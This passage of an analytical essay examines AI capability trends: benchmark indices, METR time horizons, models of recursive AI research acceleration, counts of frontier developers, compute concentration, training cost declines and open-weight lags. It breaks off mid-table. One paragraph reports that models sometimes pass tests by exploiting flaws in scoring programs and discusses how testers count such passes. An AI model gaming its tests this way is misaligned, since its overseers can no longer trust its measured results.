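Training compute didn't start growing twice as fast in 2024, when capability growth accelerated. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Across individual models, capability also follows the size of the training run only loosely. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but scored 12 points higher, close to a year's progress on the current trend. Grok 4, the largest known run, scored 146.9, three points below GPT-5. Capability and training compute have both grown, as the second premise requires,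 but a slowdown in one does not necessarily mean an equal slowdown in the other.

Epoch AI's index is too imprecise to show whether progress has recently sped up or slowed down. Its 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress at the current rate. In November 2026, Epoch AI rebuilt the index on a Bayesian model to get better-justified estimates of this uncertainty.

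### How a benchmark fills up

The ECI formula also explains why steady progress looks abrupt on a single test. For example, a hypothetical benchmark might have a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.4, while the best model improves by 14 points a year.

| Months | Capability of best model | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 2% |
| 4 | 145 | 12% |
| 9 | 150 | 50% |
| 13 | 155 | 88% |
| 17 | 160 | 98% |

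Each step adds five points of capability, but the middle steps add 38 percentage points to the score and the outer ones only 10. AI would seem barely able to do the test for the first four months, then would seem to improve very rapidly for the next nine, after which progress would seem to stop.

According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, was about 5 per cent when the tier launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent in September 2026. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between and reduced it to 43 problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the result to 98 per cent and calls the benchmark saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for their scores to show which is better.

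Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve in full. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, recorded a best score of 0.5 per cent at its release in March 2026 and 30 per cent in July. OpenAI claims 99.9 per cent for Astra, but that score depends on features OpenAI designed for the harness, the software that feeds the puzzles to a model and manages its memory. On the same day, Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models from different developers. The difference is larger than the whole gain between March and July, so a chart that mixed the two harnesses would be badly misleading.

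A model can saturate a benchmark without mastering the skill the benchmark is named after. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that language models had beaten people on a reading-comprehension benchmark by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon uses a more intuitive unit, hours of human work. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. AI models then attempt the same tasks. The easiest tasks in the original study took a person a few seconds, and the hardest were research problems on which most experts could make progress in eight hours. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the time the task takes people. The model's 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives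 it a 50 per cent chance of success.

A five-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, so a model might finish them in minutes rather than work alone for five hours. It doesn't show that the model can do any five-hour job, because the tasks tested are mostly in software and have answers that a computer can check.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on a new set of tasks, and most of the results fell within the earlier margins of error. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, from August 2025, had one of 214 minutes. That is almost six doublings in 29 months, but the doubling time depends on which models are included in the fit. The last column shows what a five-hour horizon would grow to at each rate.

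| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth a year | Five-hour horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x | 66 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x | 240 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17x | 1,500 hours |

In working time, 66 hours is less than two weeks and 1,500 hours is about nine months. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the later data, calculates a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models, half of METR's original estimate. That is tenfold growth a year. Its author warns that the choice of tasks may account for this result, because METR tests coding and AI companies put disproportionate effort into it. But the author also finds that growth in the ECI, which covers more subjects, sped up at about the same time.

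The horizon's exponential growth is consistent with the ECI's linear growth. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the ECI rose by 24 points while the horizon doubled six times, so each doubling corresponds to about 4 points. At 14 ECI points a year, the horizon would double every three and a half months. People who call capability growth exponential and people who call it linear may be describing the same progress in different units.

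Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that many people expect horizons to eventually grow faster than exponentially, because long tasks rely on general skills such as planning and correcting errors. A model that has the skills for a task of several weeks might need few additional skills for one of several months. Growth could speed up in this way even if research didn't.

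### Past the longest tasks

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data in February 2026. A few later models provide a check on that curve. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May, had one of at least 16 hours. Horizons were evidently still rising in early 2026. METR can say little about what has happened since, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to make, since properly timing a 100-hour task would require METR to pay several experts for two and a half weeks each.

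The estimates are rough even below the ceiling. In Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, METR's Joel Becker said, "We're increasingly nervous about the measurements that we're putting out there". In March 2026, METR corrected its method and cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. At a doubling time of 89 days, a horizon 20 per cent shorter puts a model only about a month behind.

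The success rate makes a much bigger difference. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 per cent success and at 27 minutes for 80 per cent, the latter being about the same as for older models. If METR's type of curve holds at higher success rates, the horizon would be about 7 minutes at 90 per cent and 7 seconds at 99 per cent. These extrapolations show why a model with an impressive headline horizon can still be unfit to run anything unattended. A low success rate is enough for some harms, though, because a criminal who can try an attack a hundred times needs only one success.

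Scores also depend on how testers count cheating, since models sometimes pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. A model that passes 60 of 100 long tasks, 15 of them by cheating, has a success rate of 60 per cent if the tester counts every pass, 45 per cent if cheating counts as failure, and 53 per cent if the tester excludes those runs. The headline horizon is the task length at which success crosses 50 per cent, so the choice decides whether these tasks fall within it. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring useful work, but a model that finds a way round the rules has still shown some skill.

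Tests with automatic scoring may also overstate how well models do ordinary jobs. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a test of six models on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two top models on the ECI. The test covered only one research institute's work, and an assistant can be very useful without being good enough to hire. But the result is strong evidence against treating saturated benchmarks as proof that AI can replace skilled staff.

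### AI that does AI research

The trends so far come from a period when people did the AI research. If AI systems start doing much of that research, better systems could produce still better ones, and past growth would be a poor guide to future growth.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest recent case for taking seriously an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less. The group behind it includes academics and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper focuses on software because new chips and data centres take years to build, while a better model can be used to develop its successor almost immediately.

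One estimate of the potential AI workforce starts with the roughly 10 trillion tokens OpenAI can generate a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that expert-level systems, which don't yet exist, will cost no more to run than current ones.

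A larger workforce might still achieve little if ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues compare these two effects using λ, which measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work on it, and β, which measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. Software quality currently doubles about every 4.5 months. The table shows nine doublings starting from that rate, with two lower values of r for comparison.

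| r | First doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 0.5 months | 17 months |
| 1.0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 41 months |
| 0.9 | 4.5 months | 7.8 months | 54 months |

AI does all the research in both the top and bottom rows, but progress becomes ten times faster in about a year and a half in the top row and slows down in the bottom row. The data can't yet distinguish between these cases. The central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the three areas the 90 per cent interval extends below 1. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that the estimates come from years when compute was growing rapidly. Some of the progress they attribute to research may have needed the extra compute, in which case their estimates of r are too high.

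Other things could slow the loop. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and if these experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible. Large training runs take months, even if a very capable AI designs them. Some tasks may also be hard to automate, and even a few of these would limit the overall speedup. If AI makes half of a project's work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster.

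### Anthropic's acceleration

AI companies publish measurements of how much of their own research AI does. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, as rated by Anthropic's own models, rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Neither figure measures how much AI speeds up research, since AI may take over the easy parts first.

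METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and reported in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that growth since October 2025 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had been 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

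Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's wider range for the true acceleration, 1.3 to 3 times, and its very uncertain estimate that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. People still led most of the research, with AI assisting. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey in a risk report, partly because such questions are hard to answer accurately.

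Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to its conclusions. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted many of METR's conclusions. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought Anthropic's earlier public statements had been too cautious. METR wrote that a risk report the company published in August "overall understates the level of acceleration".

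The finding seems to conflict with Epoch AI's index, on which the frontier was still rising by 14 points a year in November. One explanation is that METR counted models Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who expects AI to automate its own research soon, argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that the acceleration is hard to see without them. The two indices also differ in content, and Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, while progress at the top of Epoch AI's comes more from mathematics.

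Another possible explanation is that Anthropic was catching up, which can happen without the frontier moving any faster. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's best released model gained about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. These rates rest on three uncertain scores, but they suggest some acceleration in Anthropic's public models too. But Anthropic went from three points behind OpenAI at the start of the faster period to slightly ahead at the end.

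METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. It also said that further automation could speed up progress again. METR saw no major obstacle to this in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

### Faster is not self-sustaining

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish faster progress from self-sustaining acceleration, in which better AI alone keeps speeding up progress even if staff numbers and compute stop growing. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration adds two effects. The first is how much existing methods help or hinder the search for new ones. The second is the improvement in AI from better methods, multiplied by the improvement in research from better AI. Together, these effects must be strong enough that a 1 per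 cent rise in efficiency increases the rate at which researchers find further improvements by more than 1 per cent. An increase of exactly 1 per cent would give ordinary exponential growth.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated that for AI progress to become self-sustaining, each extra point on the ECI would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Reports from AI engineers suggested a gain of about 9 per cent per point since coding agents came out. Over a year in which the ECI rises 14 points, a gain of 9 per cent per point multiplies productivity by 3.3, while 15 per cent multiplies it by 7. They concluded in September 2026 that self-sustaining acceleration had not begun, but that the gain per point was rising and might soon cross the threshold. Both percentages are rough. The 9 per cent relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, the kind of evidence METR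 distrusts, so the true gain could be well below it.

METR's November report does not settle whether AI progress is self-amplifying. It found that Anthropic's compute was still growing, though not at a faster rate than before. AI assistance could also double the pace of research once without accelerating it further, and a year of data from that would look much like the first year of a runaway process. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, showing that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification and that self-amplification can begin before progress visibly accelerates. The clearest test would be whether a developer's models kept improving at an increasing rate after its staff and compute stopped growing, but no frontier developer plans to stop expanding either.

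## How many developers work at the frontier

The third premise is that the number of actors with a given capability grows quickly. The smallest group of such actors is the developers that can train a leading model themselves. Researchers usually count models, which are easier to find, instead of developers. But one developer can release several models a year, so the number of models can rise without any new developers entering the field.

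### Models above 1e25 FLOP

The most closely watched training compute threshold is 1e25 FLOP, which EU law uses to identify the largest models. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models probably trained with at least that much compute. Its researchers reviewed recent releases from seven companies known to have enough hardware. They then searched benchmark leaderboards, including Chinese ones, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models.

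The total of 33 models is uncertain. Epoch AI rates nine of the estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Some of the estimates come from benchmark scores, and when Epoch AI tried that method on models of known size, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. Epoch AI also lists 22 models that it thinks fell below the threshold but can't rule out. Dropping the speculative cases would lower the total to 23, and adding those 22 models to the original 33 would raise it to 55.

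Sorting the 33 models by developer gives a much shorter list.

| Developer | Country | Models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 8 |
| Google | United States | 6 |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 |
| Inflection, Meta, xAI | United States | 2 each |
| Nvidia | United States | 1 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | 2 |
| ByteDance, Huawei | China | 1 each |
| Mistral | France | 2 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 |

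Twelve developers made all 33 models on the list, and three of those developers made 19 of them. The count may overstate OpenAI's share, since the list has separate entries for o1 and o3, two reasoning models that OpenAI probably built on top of an existing model.

### Forecasts to 2028 and 2030

The first model counted above 1e26 FLOP, a threshold ten times higher, is Grok-3, from February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 10 models above this threshold by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The projection extends past trends in spending on the largest training run, the number of notable models each year and how many of them come close to the largest in training compute. If spending levels off once developers have finished the clusters already under construction, the 2030 figure drops to 61. If investors come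 to expect widespread automation and the resulting investment boom reaches many developers, it rises to 528.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start from the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1x a year. They assume that training released models takes up 40 per cent of it in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent after that. They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

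| By the end of | Models above 1e25 FLOP | Models above 1e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

These totals grow by more models above 1e25 each year (22, then 32, 40 and 48), but the growth isn't exponential because the yearly multiple falls from 1.96 to 1.71, 1.52 and 1.41. Epoch AI's projection follows the same pattern, roughly tripling in its first year and growing about 1.7x a year between 2028 and 2030.

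Kumar and Manning checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count fell inside the forecast interval. This is limited support because the method was already fitted to those years. Counts after 2023 are a better test. Epoch AI's count above 1e25 FLOP rose from 24 at the end of 2024 to 33 by mid-2025, a pace that would give about 42 by the end of the year, close to the forecast of 45. Later years are harder to check because published figures are lacking.

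Neither forecast requires any new developers. The count would rise from 33 models in mid-2025 to 165 at the end of 2028 if the twelve developers in the first table each released about three a year. Epoch AI lists forecasting the number of developers as future work.

### Why the count climbs while the leading group stays small

Researchers can count the models whose training compute is close to that of the largest model at the time, rather than those above a fixed threshold. Kumar and Manning measure closeness in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a model within one order of magnitude of the largest took at least a tenth as much compute to train. The table compares the number of new models within each range in past years with the median forecasts.

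| Share of the largest model's compute | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025–2028, each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a third (0.5 orders) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6–8 |
| At least a tenth (1 order) | 7 | 19 | 16 | 11 | 14–16 |
| At least a thirtieth (1.5 orders) | 11 | 27 | 22 | 17 | 20–24 |

Kumar and Manning summarize the forecasts as roughly 7, 15 and 21 to 22 models a year, with no upward trend. The uncertainty is wide, with a 2028 interval of 7 to 35 for models within one order of magnitude.

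The number of models above a fixed threshold can grow quickly even if the number near the frontier stays steady, because the frontier keeps moving up. Growth of 5x a year is about 0.7 orders of magnitude. One year after the largest model reaches a threshold, that threshold is 0.7 orders below the frontier, and after two years it is 1.4 below. By then almost every model within 1.5 orders of the largest passes it, which is about 20 models a year. The next table extends this calculation at the same rate of roughly 14 models per order of magnitude.

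| Years since the frontier reached the threshold | Distance below the frontier (orders of magnitude) | Models passing it that year | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 20 | 31 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 30 | 61 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 40 | 101 |

In this example the yearly additions rise by ten a year, much as Kumar and Manning's rise by eight to ten. The running total grows roughly with the square of the time elapsed, which is fast at first but eventually slower than any exponential. All of the acceleration comes from the growth in training compute, so citing the rising number of large models as further evidence, on top of rising compute, counts the same trend twice.

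The flat forecast for the leading group is also somewhat suspect, because it follows almost directly from Kumar and Manning's assumptions. In the middle of their assumed range, the largest run uses 16 per cent of a year's training compute, so total training compute is about 6.3 times that of the largest run. About 90 per cent of the total, or 5.7 times the largest run, goes to models within one order of magnitude of the largest. If those models average two-fifths of the largest run's compute, there are about 14 of them. Nothing in this calculation changes from year to year, so the group can't grow however many chips the world adds.

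The historical record is short and uneven. The number of developers within one order of magnitude of the frontier rose from 7 in 2020 to 19 in 2021, then fell to 11 by 2023. Epoch AI finds growth of 11 per cent a year since 2010, which would double the group in six or seven years, but calls the trend weak. The record is consistent with slow growth or no growth, but not with growth anywhere near as fast as that of compute.

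For some risks, the relevant count is the number of developers whose models exceed a fixed capability level. A model that can help someone make a pathogen, for example, doesn't become safer when a competitor trains a bigger one. The number of developers in the leading group matters more for dangers that appear first in the most capable systems, before anyone has learned to defend against them. It also matters more for estimating how many companies would have to agree before the frontier could slow down.

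### The developers of late 2026

Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* says "a handful of companies and research labs" develop the world's most powerful systems. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines frontier developers as both those with the most compute and those that compete globally with less, such as the leading Chinese companies.

The developers with the most compute are all American. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each had for research, training and inference at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which SpaceX now owns.

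| Developer | Median (millions of H100s) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The order of the first two could easily be wrong. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that Google and Meta also use their chips for other purposes, such as choosing advertisements, and that the share going to their AI labs is largely guesswork. DeepMind's share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds of Google's total. The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo about the company that its rival OpenAI wrote for investors.

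China has more developers, each with less compute. Citing a count by the newspaper Nikkei, NDTV reports that ten leading Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, Tencent and Xiaomi, launched 16 models in September 2026. NDTV itself counted at least 10 to 12 from the five big American developers that month, including variants of existing models. Newcomers are still appearing in China. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* reports that Meituan, best known for food delivery, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, but treats the claim as needing verification.

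Longer lists also suggest that China's share of the field has grown. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, April 2024) listed 81 models trained with more than 1e23 FLOP, 43 of them American and 19 Chinese. *Research and Development* (Stanford HAI, 2026), a chapter of the AI Index, counts 59 notable American models and 35 Chinese ones in 2025. The number of Chinese models for every ten American ones was between four and five on the earlier list and about six on the later one, but the lists use different criteria, so the size of the change is uncertain. Companies dominate both lists, with industry producing more than 90 per cent of the notable models of 2025. Only two of the 81 earlier models came from universities working alone.

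Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, added up the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. Mistral and Aramco, which are based elsewhere, have each trained a model with more than 1e25 FLOP, but training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year, so passing that threshold once doesn't keep a developer near the frontier.

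### Who has the chips

The five American developers together had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38 per cent of Epoch AI's worldwide figure of 16 million. Most AI compute was therefore outside the leading labs, but its ownership was still concentrated. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024.

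Concentrated chip ownership means that a newcomer outside China usually has to rent from one of a few companies, several of which also build or fund frontier models. Concentration doesn't by itself keep newcomers out, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and reached the frontier by renting them. A newcomer also needs far more compute than the final training run takes, as Denain and Wu found.

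The supply of chips limits the number of developers at the frontier far more than it limits the wider field. Sixteen million H100s running for nine months at 40 per cent utilisation could complete about 300 training runs the size of Grok 4's, the largest known run of 2025, but only about ten of the size that the compute trend projects by August 2027. Very few organisations could therefore set the next record, although hundreds could in principle match the 2025 one if they could get the chips and the expertise.

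Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is an example of this difference. From satellite images, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026, at a total cost of $6.4 billion. It runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts its computing power at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, though 81,000 is closer to 5 per cent of the 1.5 million H100-equivalents estimated for Colossus 2 in November 2026.

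If Ascend chips could reach the same 40 per cent utilisation, Horinger could do 7.6e26 FLOP of training in nine months, about one and a half times the compute used to train Grok 4, the American record in mid-2025. A Chinese developer could then pass that record using only Chinese chips at one site, but it would still be falling behind American developers. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million.

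The shortage goes beyond one site. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3x to 9x. Multiplied together, these gaps mean Nvidia would produce roughly 200 times as much total computing power as Huawei in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028. Chinese developers also use Nvidia chips, so these ratios overstate their disadvantage, but Huawei alone can do little to reduce it.

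Yet Chinese models are competitive. In the Rhodium Group study *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judge China to be at parity with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models but well behind them in semiconductors and cloud computing. Some of this parity may come from better methods and some from distillation. American companies and officials accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models. Distillation takes far fewer chips, but it can't advance the frontier by itself.

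### Growth in the number of developers

The number of frontier developers has not grown exponentially on any available measure. The closest thing to a historical series comes from the release dates of the models on Epoch AI's list. OpenAI, Google and Inflection had released models trained with over 1e25 FLOP by the end of 2023. Eight more developers did so in 2024, but only one more, Huawei, did in the first half of 2025. Three points can't establish a growth rate, and these look more like a burst than steady doubling. Epoch AI's search may also have missed some obscure developers.

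Grok-3 was the largest model on the list, at 4.6e26 FLOP. Only five developers had a model with at least a tenth of that compute: xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Meta's model was still in training. These five also had the most compute at the end of the year. Adding the ten Chinese companies in Nikkei's count would give 15 developers, although some of those ten may be followers rather than rivals at the frontier.

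The third premise, about builders, holds if "a given capability" means a fixed level. Each year more organisations can train a model of 2023's standard, and falling costs will add to their number. But the group advancing the frontier is not multiplying, so the premise fails if it refers to that group.

The group of frontier developers could even shrink. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning expected more developers to join the largest training runs and named Inflection and Mistral among the newcomers. Neither company was among the five with the most compute by the end of that year. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole.

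## How quickly a given capability becomes cheap and widely held

The third premise can hold even though few developers work at the frontier, because capabilities spread to other developers. As methods improve and chips get cheaper, smaller developers can repeat the leaders' training for less money. They can also save effort through distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or someone steals them, other people can use its capabilities without training a model themselves.

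### The falling price of a training run

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same capability. The common estimate of about 3x a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which found that the compute needed for a given pre-training loss halves every 8.4 months. That is 2.7x a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.8x to 6.3x (halving times of 14.3 to 4.5 months).

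Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got about 6x by using benchmark scores instead of loss. They assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from extra compute under an unchanged training recipe and b is the quality of the recipe. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, which gave an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. After a year, a developer with the newer recipe could therefore match an old model with e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9, times less compute.

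Small errors in k have a large effect on this result. With the same rise in b, a k of 0.20 gives 4.4x a year and a k of 0.12 gives 12x. Ho and colleagues' full range across the three families is 1x to 50x, and their central estimate rises to 9x if they track the models with the best recipes instead of the most capable ones. Benchmark scores also reflect post-training improvements, which pre-training loss does not measure, so part of the difference between 3x and 6x is probably real.

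There are also estimates of 16x to 60x a year. Ho and colleagues' method gives 20x to 30x for one model family, LLaMA 3.1, but they were suspicious of that result because k was much lower than in the other two families and they couldn't explain why.

The table shows how long the cost of a $100 million training run would take to fall to $1 million at each rate. The last column also accounts for cheaper chips, using the 49 per cent yearly gain in performance per dollar that Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

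| Efficiency gain a year | Better methods alone | With cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 4.2 years | 3.1 years |
| 6x | 2.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 16x | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 60x | 1.1 years | 1.0 years |

In two older cases, training costs fell at rates near the slow end of this range. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to get the same performance for a tenth of the price. Costs fell by about 3.8x a year in the first case and 3.2x in the second, and both figures include the effect of cheaper chips.

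Small developers may save less than the headline rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that save more compute in larger training runs. Transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, replaced an older kind called LSTMs, and developers found a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text used to train it. The evidence is partly extrapolation, but if the finding is right, the last part of the fall from $100 million to $1 million would take longer than the table implies, because the savings shrink as training runs get smaller.

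Followers have to pay for experiments as well as the final training run. They can skip many of the leaders' failed experiments if they know which methods worked, but leaders have become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none of this information for GPT-4 in 2023. When methods are kept secret, followers have to wait for leaks, hire the leaders' staff or rediscover the methods themselves.

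### Copying instead of rebuilding

Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released with open weights in January 2026, shows how cheaply a developer can match an earlier model. Epoch AI estimates that it took 5.8e24 FLOP to train, about 1/86 of what Grok 4 had taken half a year earlier. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in the May 2026 edition of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Grok 4 147.4. At 40 per cent utilisation and the chip rental prices that Denain and Wu assumed, Kimi's final training run would have cost $6 million to $12 million, compared with $500 million to $1 billion for Grok 4's.

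Comparing Kimi K2.5 with Grok 4 exaggerates the drop in compute, because Grok 4 used a lot of compute for its score. GPT-5 scored 150 a month after Grok 4 with perhaps 6.6e25 FLOP, 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5. Even an elevenfold drop in under six months is faster than any of the central estimates of how quickly algorithmic efficiency improves.

Distillation might explain some of the saving, because the training compute of a "student" model doesn't include the compute used to train its "teacher". Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimates for this reason, so a follower that distils could catch up faster than their 6x figure implies, though it still has to wait until it can query the teacher.

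Theft could give someone a frontier model before its public release. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as actors that might break into a leading developer and take its weights. But a company or government that steals a model has good reason to keep it private, so a theft might add only one holder, whereas publishing the weights puts no limit on the number.

### Months behind the frontier

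The easiest way to measure how quickly a capability spreads is the lag of open-weight models, the time between a closed model reaching some level and an open one matching it. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses a benchmark called WeirdML and finds that Meta's Llama 3 405B took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model.

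On the ECI, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different composite score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model 3.4 months older.

Government testers found somewhat longer lags for the same model, GLM-5.2. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, and also tested them on simulated company networks. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performed like a closed model four months older on the tasks and like one almost seven months older on the networks. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)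 tests models in several subjects, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, has the most recent estimates. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that open-weight models were about seven months behind closed models on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. In October, it found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier.

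| Source | Ability tested | Reading from | Lag in months |
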